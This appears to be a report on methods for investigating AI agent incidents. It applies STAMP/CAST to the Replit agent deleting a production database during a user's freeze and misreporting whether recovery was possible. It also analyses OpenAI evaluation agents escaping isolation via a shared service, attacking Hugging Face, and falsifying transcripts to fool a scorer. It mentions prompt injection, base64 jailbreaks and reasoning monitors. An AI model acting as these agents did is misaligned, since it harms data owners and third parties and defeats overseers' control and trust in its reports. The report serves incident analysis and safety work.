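Publishing only totals does not fully protect confidentiality. Suppose a regulator publishes a category once it contains five reports. A competitor could submit four false reports and wait. If the category then appears, the competitor knows that somebody else has reported an incident of that kind.

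Using AI systems to write or analyse incident reports adds another risk. The purchase log contains the hostile page's hidden text, so an agent asked to summarise the log would read the same instructions that may have misled the first agent.

Even accurate logs may be deleted too soon. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, although the Digital Omnibus postponed this rule. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker can compromise a system gradually and that the logs may expire before anyone notices. If a web page plants a false note in an agent's memory in January and the agent first acts on it in August, the January log may be gone. Engineers could delete the note, but they might never learn how it got there. Companies could avoid this by keeping the record of a memory's origin for as long as they keep the memory.

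The Act also does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a company could keep its logs for the full six months and still lack the evidence an investigator needs.

### The root-cause duty in the EU's Code of Practice

Under Commitment 9 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies that sign the code must report the chain of events behind a serious incident, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the timetable: a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

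The code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The reporting commitment applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it would not usually cover a company that only builds an agent on someone else's model.

Staggered reports make sense because a company rarely knows the cause within days. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission asks for little causal detail at first, with questions such as "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definite root causes to the final report. They warn that open questions without enough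 guidance may produce uninformative answers.

The duty could also lead companies to focus too narrowly on the model. The third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, required the root cause analysis to describe the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". An analysis that covered only these could explain why a model wrote a deletion command but not why the database accepted it, which automated failure attribution also omits. The company would have to explain that in its account of the chain of events.

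### Whether "cognitive error" explains anything

A pilot's fatigue can help explain a crash because investigators have separate evidence for it, such as duty rosters. With a model, the evidence for a cognitive error is often the same behaviour that the error is meant to explain. For the Replit deletion, "failed to prioritise the freeze" would only describe the behaviour again, as "plan adherence failure" does.

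Ezell and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour, and use them to suggest hypotheses without assuming the agent has a human-like mind. However, this definition doesn't make every label informative.

A label starts to explain an incident when it predicts what will happen in other cases. In 2023, researchers found that some models refused malicious requests in plain English but complied when the same requests were written in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. Ezell and colleagues classify this as an understanding failure. If that is right, other disguises, such as a less common language, should also work, and engineers can test this. If they do work, engineers would have reason to prefer a repair that covers disguised requests in general over a filter for base64.

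Investigators of agent incidents can often test such predictions by rerunning the model, and they can check exactly what text it received. Plane crash investigators cannot rerun a pilot or recover everything the pilot saw.

The comparison with pilots works less well for deliberate rule-breaking. HFACS separates errors from violations, while Ezell and colleagues have no category for violations and would put both a misread instruction and a disregarded one under cognitive errors. In EchoLeak, they could not tell whether Copilot mistook the email's commands for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. A company that blocks every route for data to leave does not need to know which happened, but a developer retraining the model does, because better recognition would not help a model that already recognises the attack.

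Ezell and colleagues also do not report any test of whether coders apply their categories consistently. The HFACS results are a reason for caution, since trained coders had trouble applying "decision error" even to people, whose decisions are much more familiar than those of AI agents.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning sometimes gives investigators direct evidence of a plan. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an OpenAI agent wrote about cheating on a coding test by skipping checks on its work, and then did so. An investigator who had only the final code might have thought the skipped checks were a mistake.

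However, research had already shown in 2023 that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Training can make the mismatch worse. The 2025 study also found that when developers strongly penalised models for reasoning about cheating, the models could learn to hide it, which would make their reasoning look cleaner without improving their behaviour.

Investigators should therefore treat an agent's written reasoning like a witness statement, which can suggest where to look but needs support from other evidence. A stated plan to cheat, followed by cheating, is strong evidence that the cheating was deliberate, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of an honest mistake.

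In the filter purchase, the agent might have written that it chose the WF-90 for its better reviews, without mentioning the hidden text. The investigator should still run the task with that text removed. If the agent then reliably buys the WF-20, the reviews were probably not the reason.

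## The Replit database deletion analysed with STAMP

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) covers why a company gave its agent access to live data, which the factors listed by Ezell and colleagues do not. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP to explain accidents as failures of control in a whole system of people, organisations and machines. It suits the Replit deletion well because nobody attacked the system, and the database, the platform and the rollback feature all seem to have worked as designed.

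### What happened

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit by telling its agent in ordinary language what he wanted. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the production database, which held live data, after more than 100 hours of work over nine days.

Lemkin had told the agent to freeze all changes. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (The Register, 2025) reports that Lemkin gave the same number in a video about the agent's other errors, including a database of 4,000 fictional people. It is therefore unclear which instruction he repeated eleven times.

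The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore it. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already said that rollbacks reverse database changes. On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent violated that one too.

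Replit has confirmed two of the central facts. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged in a post on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data (SFist, 2025). When Replit later announced a fix, it said that its apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data (excerpted in PulseAugur).

Lemkin and SaaStr are the sources for the freeze, the size of the loss and the agent's replies, and screenshots support their account. The evidence is weakest on why the agent deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and SaaStr adds that the agent had just received empty results from the database. Tom's Hardware quotes a question in which Lemkin accused the agent of deleting the database without permission. A language model may well answer such a question with a confession, whether or not the confession is accurate.

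SaaStr reports that Masad announced an overhaul within 72 hours, with four main changes:

- separate databases for development and live use, with the agent restricted to development by default;
- better checkpoints, which are saved states of the app, and a one-click restore;
- a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without changing anything;
- access for the agent to Replit's own documentation on backups and rollback.

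### How STAMP explains an accident

Many older methods look for the part that broke. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* adds that an accident can also come from unsafe interactions between components that all worked.

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, directs a process through control actions and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, meaning its beliefs about the current state of the process and how that state can change (Thomas, 2018). If the controller is software, its "beliefs" are only the information it acts on.

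A thermostat, for example, controls the heating by switching it on and off, using feedback from a thermometer. If someone puts the thermometer on a sunny windowsill, the thermostat will leave the heating off in a cold house because its process model is wrong, even though the thermostat, thermometer and heating all work.

*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, which draws on Leveson's work, lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

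| How the action is unsafe | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when safety requires it | The platform does not suspend the agent's write access when a freeze begins |
| A controller gives it when it is dangerous | The agent sends a deletion command to the live database |
| It comes too early or too late | The agent restructures a table before the backup has finished |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The platform restores write access while the user still wants the freeze |

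Two methods use this model. Analysts use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before an accident. They identify the losses to avoid, map the controllers, examine how each control action could be unsafe in these four ways, and then work out what could lead to each unsafe action.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) investigates an accident that has happened. *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary by the programmer Joel Parker Henderson of Leveson's 2019 handbook, gives five steps:

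1. Assemble the basic facts: the system, the loss, the hazard behind it, the safety constraint that should have prevented the hazard, and the events, described without blame.
2. Model the control structure that existed to prevent this type of hazard.
3. Examine each component's part in the loss, and why its behaviour seemed right at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, economic pressure or changes that nobody reviewed.
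5. Recommend changes, assign responsibility for them, and set up feedback to show whether they worked.

### What CAST found in a plane crash

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for the aircraft, instead of runway 22. The aircraft had no fault, so "pilot error" would be a true description.

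Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, used CAST to examine why the crew believed they were on runway 22. Their airport chart did not show how construction had changed the taxi route, and Comair had not passed on a local notice about it. It was dark, and the two runways looked very similar from where the aircraft stopped. The air traffic controller, who was short of sleep and handling both tower and radar duties alone, cleared the flight for take-off without checking its position.

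The analysis then turns to the higher levels of the control structure. The federal air traffic organisation had only verbally told the airport to staff tower and radar separately, and the facility took this as a preference. Managers also believed that limiting overtime was unrelated to safety. Retraining the pilots would have left these conditions in place for the next crew.

### An illustrative CAST analysis of the deletion

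Public facts about the Replit deletion are enough to illustrate STAMP, but a real investigation would also need Replit's logs and interviews with its staff. The beliefs this section attributes to Replit and its agent are inferences, which that evidence could prove wrong.

The loss was SaaStr's live data, at least until the rollback. The hazard was that development work could change live data without the user's permission. The safety constraint, which reverses the hazard, is that the system must prevent unauthorised changes to live data, whatever commands the agent writes.

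In the STAMP control structure, Replit, the company, designs the platform and decides what the agent may access. Lemkin instructs the agent. The agent sends commands through the platform to the database, which is the controlled process. As feedback, the database returns results to the agent, the agent reports to Lemkin, and Lemkin and other users complain to Replit.

**Each controller.** The database carried out a valid command from an authorised connection, so it did not fail. The four controllers above it are more informative:

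| Controller | What it did | What it believed | Why that seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin | Declared a freeze and relied on the agent to obey it | The agent would stop, and development had its own database | Separate databases are normal practice, and Replit advertised itself as "The safest place for vibe coding" |
| Agent | Deleted live data, then gave false advice about recovery | Possibly that empty results meant a fault it had to fix, and that rollback did not cover databases | It changed the same database in ordinary work and could not read the documentation on rollback |
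| Platform | Passed the deletion command to the database | The agent had permission to make changes | It had no setting through which a user could declare a freeze |
| Replit | Shipped apps with one database and gave the agent write access to it | Checkpoints and rollback gave users enough protection | One database is simpler to work with, and rollback did in fact recover the data |

There is some evidence for the entries for Replit. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit engineering post, gives simpler changes as the advantage of a shared database. Replit had also added previews of earlier checkpoints in May, two months before the deletion, so it was already investing in ways to restore earlier versions (Replit, 2025). It's harder to say what the agent "believed" without its full trace.

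### Flaws in the control structure

According to SaaStr, the freeze consisted only of instructions to the agent, so the agent alone enforced a rule meant to restrain it. Fortune called the freeze a protective measure intended to prevent any changes to production systems, which makes it sound like a software setting.

The shared database made this much more dangerous. Developers routinely delete and rebuild tables in development, where the data is usually disposable. On Replit, the same command sent over the same connection could destroy customers' records, and neither the platform nor the database could distinguish the two cases.

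The agent that had deleted the database was also Lemkin's main source of information about recovering it. He asked it whether a rollback would work, and its answer was wrong. Replit's documentation had the right answer, but a user in an emergency is likely to ask the assistant that is already open.

A further flaw in the original design was that it gave beginners as much control over live data as an engineer would have, but relied on them to know what precautions to take. The Register notes that Replit promoted the service with the story of a manager who had "0 coding skills". A post in *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a discussion on Replit's forum, observes that separating development from production is second nature to software engineers but that newcomers need help to understand it.

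By April 2025, months before the deletion, some users had complained to Replit that its agent wrote directly to their only database, and at least one had set up separate databases with another provider. Lemkin mentioned in his posts that Replit had promised improvements, so the company may already have been working on them.

### Which repairs follow

| Repair | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
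|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Development work by the agent that reaches live data | Destructive changes that a person moves into production |
| A freeze that removes write access | Changes by the agent during the freeze, whatever it decides | Mistakes outside a freeze |
| A restore function beyond the agent's reach | Permanent loss of the data | Downtime, and the loss of anything saved since the restore point |
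| Recovery options that the platform shows users directly | Dependence on the agent's advice | The deletion itself |

Separate databases are the most durable of these, because they also protect live data when no freeze is in effect. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. Publishing an app therefore no longer exposes its live data to the agent's everyday work.

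The protection did not reach everyone at once. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit introduced the split between development and production databases for new apps. In *Development Database?*, another forum discussion, a user finds a database labelled "Development Database" containing real customers' data. Replit's *Database Upgrade* still makes an exception for deployed apps that share a development database, so some older apps may lack the separation.

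Digital Watch adds that developers had to move changes into production by hand, but that Replit planned to let the agent help with this. That would give the agent a new path to live data, and the original hazard could return unless something other than the agent checks each change. An engineer would probably be more likely to notice this risk after recording the incident as a violation of a specific constraint rather than as "agent disobeyed freeze".

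Replit's list of changes does not include a true code freeze. Planning mode addresses one reason for wanting a freeze, since it lets users talk to the agent without risking their code. However, SaaStr concluded that users still could not enforce a freeze. Giving the agent access to documentation should improve its advice but does not guarantee that the advice is right.

Recovery has improved. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how to restore a production database to an earlier point in time, but the Core plan keeps only seven days of history, so a company that noticed a deletion on the eighth day would be too late. The PocketOS deletion also erased the backups, which shows why the agent should have no control over the restore points either.

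### The same incident as "five whys"

The "five whys" is a much quicker method. An investigator asks why the event happened, then why that cause occurred, and continues for about five rounds. Lemkin's posts could easily produce this chain:

1. Why did SaaStr lose its data? The agent deleted the database.
2. Why did the agent delete it? It received empty results and tried to fix the problem.
3. Why didn't it ask first? It skipped the step of showing its proposed changes.
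4. Why did it skip that step? It did not treat the freeze as binding.
5. Why not? The agent ignored its instructions.

Each answer may be true, although the second relies on the agent's own account. Lemkin had already tried the obvious fix, a firmer instruction. Replit would benefit from switching to a model that follows instructions more reliably, but other companies' agents, such as Gemini CLI, have also destroyed users' data.

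A defender of the five whys can reply that the investigator asked the wrong second question. Asking "Why did the database accept the command?" leads to the agent's permissions, then to the shared database, and then to Replit's wish to keep things simple for beginners. That chain is just as short and points to a durable fix.

This is a fair reply, but nothing in the method prompts the investigator to ask the better question. A chain follows one branch, and an investigator who starts with the most visible actor will tend to stay with that actor. CAST requires the analyst to account for every controller, including those that only passed a command along. MIT OpenCourseWare compares the alternative to a game of "whack a mole", in which an organisation fixes symptoms and keeps having the same accident.

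### STAMP applied to other AI systems

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) reduced 100 records from the AI Incident Database to 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. None of these was specific to AI, but Walsh and Schulker suggest that the unsafe control actions and the remedies may be.

They also did a full CAST analysis of a health system that used a model to choose patients for extra care. The program automatically enrolled patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to doctors. The developers had trained the model to predict future insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to use fewer services for the same illnesses, so the model gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients.

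A cause-based label would be "wrong training target", and Walsh and Schulker do recommend a different target, such as the number of active chronic conditions. They also found that administrators had approved the model without feedback on how it performed in use, and that the engineers knew little about the medical and social setting. Doctors trusted the scores and showed a similar bias in their own decisions. Having a doctor approve each case would therefore work only if the doctor did not share the model's bias.

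Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies STPA, the preventive method, to the most advanced AI systems. Developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts, but Mylius found no systematic procedure in them for identifying hazards. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causal factors that unstructured methods may miss. A stronger claim would require two teams to analyse the same system, one with STPA and one without.

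A simple version of STPA could have exposed Replit's problem before launch. The action "agent changes the database" is dangerous if the database holds live data or the user has declared a freeze, so an analyst would look for whatever prevents it in those conditions. Hindsight makes this action easy to pick out, but an analyst using STPA asks the same question about every control action and doesn't have to guess which one will cause trouble.

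In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) connect the general ways a control loop can fail to particular properties of AI, and turn these into a set of prompts for people who run such systems. They stress that the whole system could be hazardous even if each AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

Barrett and colleagues' framework covers a simple control loop in operation. It does not yet fully address systems with several agents, systems that modify their own training, or control shared between people and AI. They also leave out alignment, and call it an open question whether the framework could apply to AI far more capable than today's.

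### Who is responsible

CAST avoids assigning blame, on the grounds that people hide information when they expect punishment. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, blame is a matter for the courts. But courts, insurers and customers need to know who should pay, and they can't learn that from a list of contributing factors.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to calculate responsibility when several agents or machines act together. Every participant signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, and the system stores all the messages in a record that reveals tampering. After an accident, the software discards any command that had no effect on the outcome. It then reruns the events with particular messages changed to check whether the accident would still have happened.

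Each possible cause gets a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented the outcome. W is the set of other messages that the test has to hold fixed, and |X| and |W| are the numbers of messages in the two sets. Suppose two agents each send a command that would delete the same table by itself. Changing only one command would not save the table, so X contains both, W is empty, and each agent's degree is 1/2.

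In the Replit case, suppose the record contained the agent's deletion command and the platform's message passing that command on. Changing either would have saved the data, so each would have a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1 because they are not shares.

Audita then reports four findings separately: whether a participant had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. A participant is culpable only if it breached a duty that someone had registered in advance. If the only registered duty was the agent's duty to respect the freeze, the agent alone would be culpable, because the platform would have breached no registered duty by relaying a valid command.

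That might be a sound verdict on the recorded participants, but it would leave an engineer with the original explanation, "the agent ignored instructions". CAST also examines whether the platform should have had a duty to enforce the freeze. The two methods work better together, because an engineer can use CAST to decide what duties the system needs and Audita to determine who breached them.

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving maths problems, where it had roughly a third of the error of a standard attribution method. On their own benchmark of robot accidents, it correctly identified the responsibility they had built into the cases and assigned no blame for genuine accidents. Its guarantees require a system that can be rerun exactly, a record of every influence between participants, and signing keys that nobody has stolen. Few commercial agents can be rerun exactly,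 and with hosted models the reruns give only statistical support. Du and Chen intend Audita's results to inform human and legal judgement.

### Objections to STAMP

One objection is that the method takes time and training. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which groups of two to five staff analysed two real events with an expert's help. The groups noted that most of their findings, including the reasons behind unsafe human behaviour, were missing from the official investigations. But reading about CAST was not enough to make people proficient, and about a third of the participants missed sessions because of other work.

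The trial supports the claim that CAST finds more causes, but it is weaker evidence that those causes were correct or that fixing them would prevent accidents. One of the trial's leaders also co-wrote the handbook for STPA. A small software company could reasonably decide that a near miss does not justify a team of four and a facilitator.

Defenders reply that even a modest effort can pay for itself. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. The defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had come earlier. People applying the method made this estimate, and nobody can test it, but two part-time engineers cost little compared with one major outage.

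A good CAST analysis also needs inside information. Outsiders know what Replit's agent did, but little about why the company chose its defaults. MIT (IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) shows that public sources can sometimes be enough. It analyses a theft of customer data from the retailer TJX, mainly using court records, but also company filings and press reports. Court records can include evidence that a company would not have volunteered, and the public sources on Replit contain nothing comparable. CAST still turns the missing information into a list of questions, such as who approved the agent's write access and what happened to users' complaints.

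The findings also depend on the analyst's model of the system. An analyst who leaves Replit's management out of the control structure will find no flaws in management. One who includes the company's investors and the developer of the underlying model might find several more flaws, and it is not obvious where to stop. MIT OpenCourseWare's rule is to add a controller whenever the analysis needs it to explain why a control did not work, which helps, but two analysts could still apply the rule differently. In the nuclear trial, teams of about four or more produced the most consistent results. HFACS has at least been tested several times for agreement between coders. CAST's main safeguard is that the analyst draws the control structure explicitly, so a critic can point to the missing part.

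The most serious worry is false assurance. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that risk estimates can give organisations a "false sense of control". (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They favour STAMP and criticise the habit of multiplying small probabilities of failure for separate components.

The Replit case shows how multiplying failure probabilities can understate risk. Suppose an engineer estimates that the agent will delete live data in 1 of 1,000 projects, and that a user will fail to recover it 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying these gives one permanent loss per million projects. But the agent that deletes the data may also tell the user that recovery is impossible, so the two failures are not independent and the true risk could be far higher. An analyst who had drawn the control structure would see that both safeguards depend on the agent.

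STAMP can also create false assurance. Kroll and colleagues criticise safety rituals that organisations perform without considering how they lead to safe outcomes, and a CAST report written to satisfy a regulator could become one. A neat diagram may also make an incomplete analysis look complete. Kroll and colleagues say that systems thinking can improve safety through continual work, but they do not promise that it will solve it.

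They also argue that before many famous disasters, people knew about the hazard, but social, political and economic pressures kept the organisation from acting. Replit's users had described the danger of a shared database months before Lemkin lost his data. Recommendations from CAST could be ignored just as easily, so the last step of the method is to assign someone to carry them out and to check whether they worked.

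## The Hugging Face break-in and causes that lie in training

An investigator can trace the Replit deletion to a shared database and an unenforced freeze without knowing much about the model. The Hugging Face break-in needs further explanation, because the agents looked for ways around their restrictions. Stronger isolation would have stopped them, but weak isolation doesn't explain why agents that were only taking a test targeted another company's systems. The way OpenAI trained them is probably part of the reason.

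Three inquiries into the incident used different evidence and reached conflicting conclusions about the agents' motive. "Motive" here means the goal that an agent's written reasoning and actions point to, and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

### The incident in outline

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI resumed a set of cybersecurity evaluations based on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a test program through one specified weakness. As proof, the agent retrieves a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with its usual cyber safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities.

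OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a shared service for installing software, which they turned into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

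Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure.

### What each inquiry could see

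Hugging Face, the victim, recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to the summary of its forensic timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It found the actions in logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them against its own platform's logs. These records are good evidence of what the agents accessed. For example, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to cybersecurity benchmarks.

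The logs contained less information about who was attacking and why. The summary refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one, and presents the motive as an inference.

OpenAI had by far the most evidence: its infrastructure logs, the evaluation runs, the models' training runs, and its own staff. It reviewed the reasoning from millions of past runs and hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. But it was investigating itself, and its technical report leaves the company's handling of alignment incidents to a separate review.

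The third inquiry was carried out by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data was from 7 July or later. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of the main message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

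| Inquiry | Main evidence | Conclusion about motive | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs and the attackers' recovered logs | To steal the test's solutions | No access to OpenAI's models or training |
| OpenAI | Infrastructure logs, evaluations and training runs | To cheat by finding solutions online | Its own incident process, still under review |
| METR and Redwood | Agents' reasoning and messages | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | Training, safeguards and planned fixes were out of scope |

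The inquiries were not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's postmortem. OpenAI's report drew on the work of METR and Redwood, who depended on OpenAI for their data. Agreement among all three is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face's explanation is the intuitive one. The agents had a test to pass, Hugging Face seemed likely to host the solutions, and the datasets the agents opened fit that explanation.

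Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they no longer needed an answer key. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. Many also had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They therefore looked for a way to make a cheat look legitimate, and hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

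The agents broke into another company largely to find out about a scorer of that kind, but OpenAI was not using one. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

A desire to fool the scorer is a more convincing explanation than simple theft, because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going. The two motives could both have been present, since hundreds of agents took part and some did search for solutions. The right repair depends on the motive. Keeping solutions off the internet would have removed most of the temptation if the agents had only wanted answers, but it would have done little about agents that wanted to fool a scorer.

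The agents' reasoning also rules out a simple misunderstanding. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing took part.

### When the trace itself is false

Most current methods for investigating agents assume that a trace records what the agent did. Here some of the traces were wrong because agents had developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set.

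All the examples the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". This is only partly reassuring, because careful falsifications are harder to find. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out.

OpenAI acknowledges in its report that models tried to tamper with their records, but says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if those transcripts differ from the logs that graders and monitors use, but neither report establishes whether they do. An investigator would need to know this to decide which copy to trust.

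The best protection is a second record that the agent cannot change. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Hugging Face's platform logs were another outside record. An investigator with only one agent's transcript, as in most research on automated failure attribution, could not make either comparison.

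The agents' aims also limited the damage. In the cases the researchers saw, agents tried to deceive the automated scorer and made no effort to mislead human investigators. They generally left their written reasoning unaltered, even when it openly described the plan to falsify a record, though another model might hide that evidence.

### Asking a participant to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than the three researchers could read in six days. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand.

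The researchers report that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The agents also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct look more reasonable or more impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack it was analyzing. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

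The alternative was probably to leave most of the evidence unread. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the commercial models the company tried first refused to process the attack logs, because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Having another developer's model reread a sample of the OpenAI transcripts would have been a useful check, since the two models would be less likely to share the same biases, but OpenAI would have had to allow its confidential data to be used that way.

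### Separating the causes

| Contributing factor | Main evidence | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach each other and the internet through a shared service | System logs and agents' transcripts | Established |
| No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the tests | OpenAI's report | Established, but its effect is an estimate |
| Staff let testing continue after early warnings | OpenAI's timeline | Established, but the reasons are unpublished |
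| Many tasks were impossible | OpenAI's results and agents' reasoning | Strong evidence |
| Training rewarded cheating and probing | OpenAI's review of training runs | The rewards are established, their effect in July is not |

**Isolation.** All three inquiries support the first factor. The agents had no direct internet access, but the shared service did. The service also had previously unknown flaws and did not separate one user's activity from another's.

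OpenAI had already repaired this service once, after agents gained administrator access to it in June and their activity made it crash on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the paths the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. The repair was close to a payload-specific patch because it closed known routes but still gave agents with the same training and the same impossible tasks access to the service. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment, which also protects against undiscovered flaws in it.

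**Monitoring.** OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had mainly used it on internal coding work and not on research evaluations. According to its report, its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made it after studying this incident, and a monitor is likely to do better on a case its developers already know than on a new one.

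People also missed chances to intervene. On 27 June, responders investigating an alert found that agents were using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the board's significance. An investigator using CAST would ask why stopping seemed unnecessary and why the information did not reach those leaders. OpenAI has announced clearer escalation rules, but its technical report does not answer either question.

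**Impossible tasks.** No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, in OpenAI's tests. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of this difference may come from how long the agents worked rather than how hard their tasks were. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, and an agent stuck on an impossible task will tend to use more of its budget. Still, the transcripts show agents concluding that a task was impossible and then looking for another way to pass.

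OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no proper way to set it. The agent took control of more of its environment than it should have and was also rewarded.

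Such probing became more common over one of the research model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The isolation failure may have contributed to the training problem. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes on the shared service since May, and OpenAI trained the research model while this was possible. If the model learned then that such services are useful for finding help, rebuilding the service in July removed the messages without changing what the model had learned.

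OpenAI's evidence shows that training rewarded this kind of behaviour and that some forms of it increased, but not how much the rewards contributed to the break-in. The model was also becoming more capable and more persistent, and either change could have increased successful probing. OpenAI itself says that training "likely" made the idea of an improvised message board more evident to the model. Measuring the rewards' contribution would require comparing the model with one trained without them.

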